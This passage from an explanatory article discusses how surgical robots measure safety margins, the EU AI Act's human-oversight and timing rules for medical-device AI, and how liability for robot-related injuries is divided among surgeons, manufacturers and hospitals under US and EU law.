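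A larger gap is that each manufacturer tests its own robot and has little reason to look for habits surgeons learned on a competitor's. A standard could define the safety margin as the shortest distance in three dimensions between any part of the cutter and the outlined structure. It could also require manufacturers to state how far the tool overshoots at a given speed and force. Designers could still choose between a spring, a stiff arm and a retracting bur, and surgeons could compare them.

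### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
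- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The provider must build in suitable measures where technically feasible, and may also specify measures for the hospital to put in place. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A surgeon could fairly argue that nobody can understand a robot's limits without knowing where it measures a margin from, but that is an interpretation of the article, which contains no explicit right to a preview or to an explanation of each setting. A manufacturer might reply that a clear manual, a warning light and a stop button are enough, although the button is of limited use for an error the surgeon can't see, such as a shifted registration.

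The Act also covers only some of the software in surgical robots. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A learned policy is clearly an AI system, but a controller that pushes back with a fixed spring force probably isn't, although its boundary can be just as misleading. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if the device needs assessment by an independent body, as surgical robots generally do.

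The duty was originally due to apply to such products in August 2027. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Robots already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a hospital could be using an older one well into the 2030s without this protection.

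### Who is responsible when the robot works as specified

If the surgeon doesn't know that the robot measures from the bur's centre, the bur can injure the nerve even though no part of the robot has broken. In the US, the patient could then claim that the surgeon was negligent, that the hospital trained its staff badly, or that the manufacturer sold a defective product.

The claim against the surgeon depends on what a reasonably competent surgeon would have known. If the manual explained the measurement clearly, the surgeon has a weak defence. If it didn't, the patient has a better case against the manufacturer. The patient can't argue that this robot was badly made, because it matches every other robot of its type, so they would have to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous or the warnings were inadequate. A cheap alternative, such as measuring from the edge, would support the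 argument about design.

US manufacturers of medical products have traditionally met their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is then expected to inform the patient. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about complications after a prostate removal with a da Vinci robot, the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot. That duty suits surgical robots well because the hospital decides which surgeons may use them and how much training those surgeons need first. The ruling binds only courts in Washington State.

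The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, is more favourable to patients than the law it replaces. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects caused by updates under its control. The patient doesn't have to prove negligence. A court may presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

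There is a strong case for putting more of the burden on manufacturers when the error comes from the meaning of a setting. They chose the meaning, usually keep the code secret, and can correct the fault on every robot at once. A surgeon can at best learn to work around it. The main objection is that manufacturers don't choose the patient, the plan or the 2 mm. If they had to pay for every bad result, they might enforce margins so wide that surgeons couldn't remove the diseased bone, or stop selling useful functions. Surgeons who expected the manufacturer to pay might also check less carefully.

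Hospitals are better placed to prevent errors caused by surgeons moving between robots, because they decide which models to buy, when to install updates and who needs retraining. No individual surgeon or manufacturer sees all of this. But a hospital can't inspect the code either, and a small one may have nobody qualified to test a robot after an update. Training has also long been disputed, and Intuitive and surgeons disagreed in 2015 about who should lead it.

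The King's College London team wants surgeons to remain the chief decision-makers and liability to be clearer. These aims conflict if being the chief decision-maker means answering for choices that nobody disclosed. In a commentary on the team's article, the roboticist Russell Taylor argues that human–robot teams need clear communication of clinical intent and shared awareness of the situation (*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*). It seems fair to hold surgeons responsible for the margin they choose, provided the manufacturer has told them what the number means and the hospital has told them when it changes.

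Proof would remain difficult under any of these arrangements. Courts can order a manufacturer to hand over its specification and logs, but they would usually have to rely on the surgeon's memory to establish what the surgeon expected "2 mm" to mean. The surgeon would be giving that account after an injury for which they might be liable.
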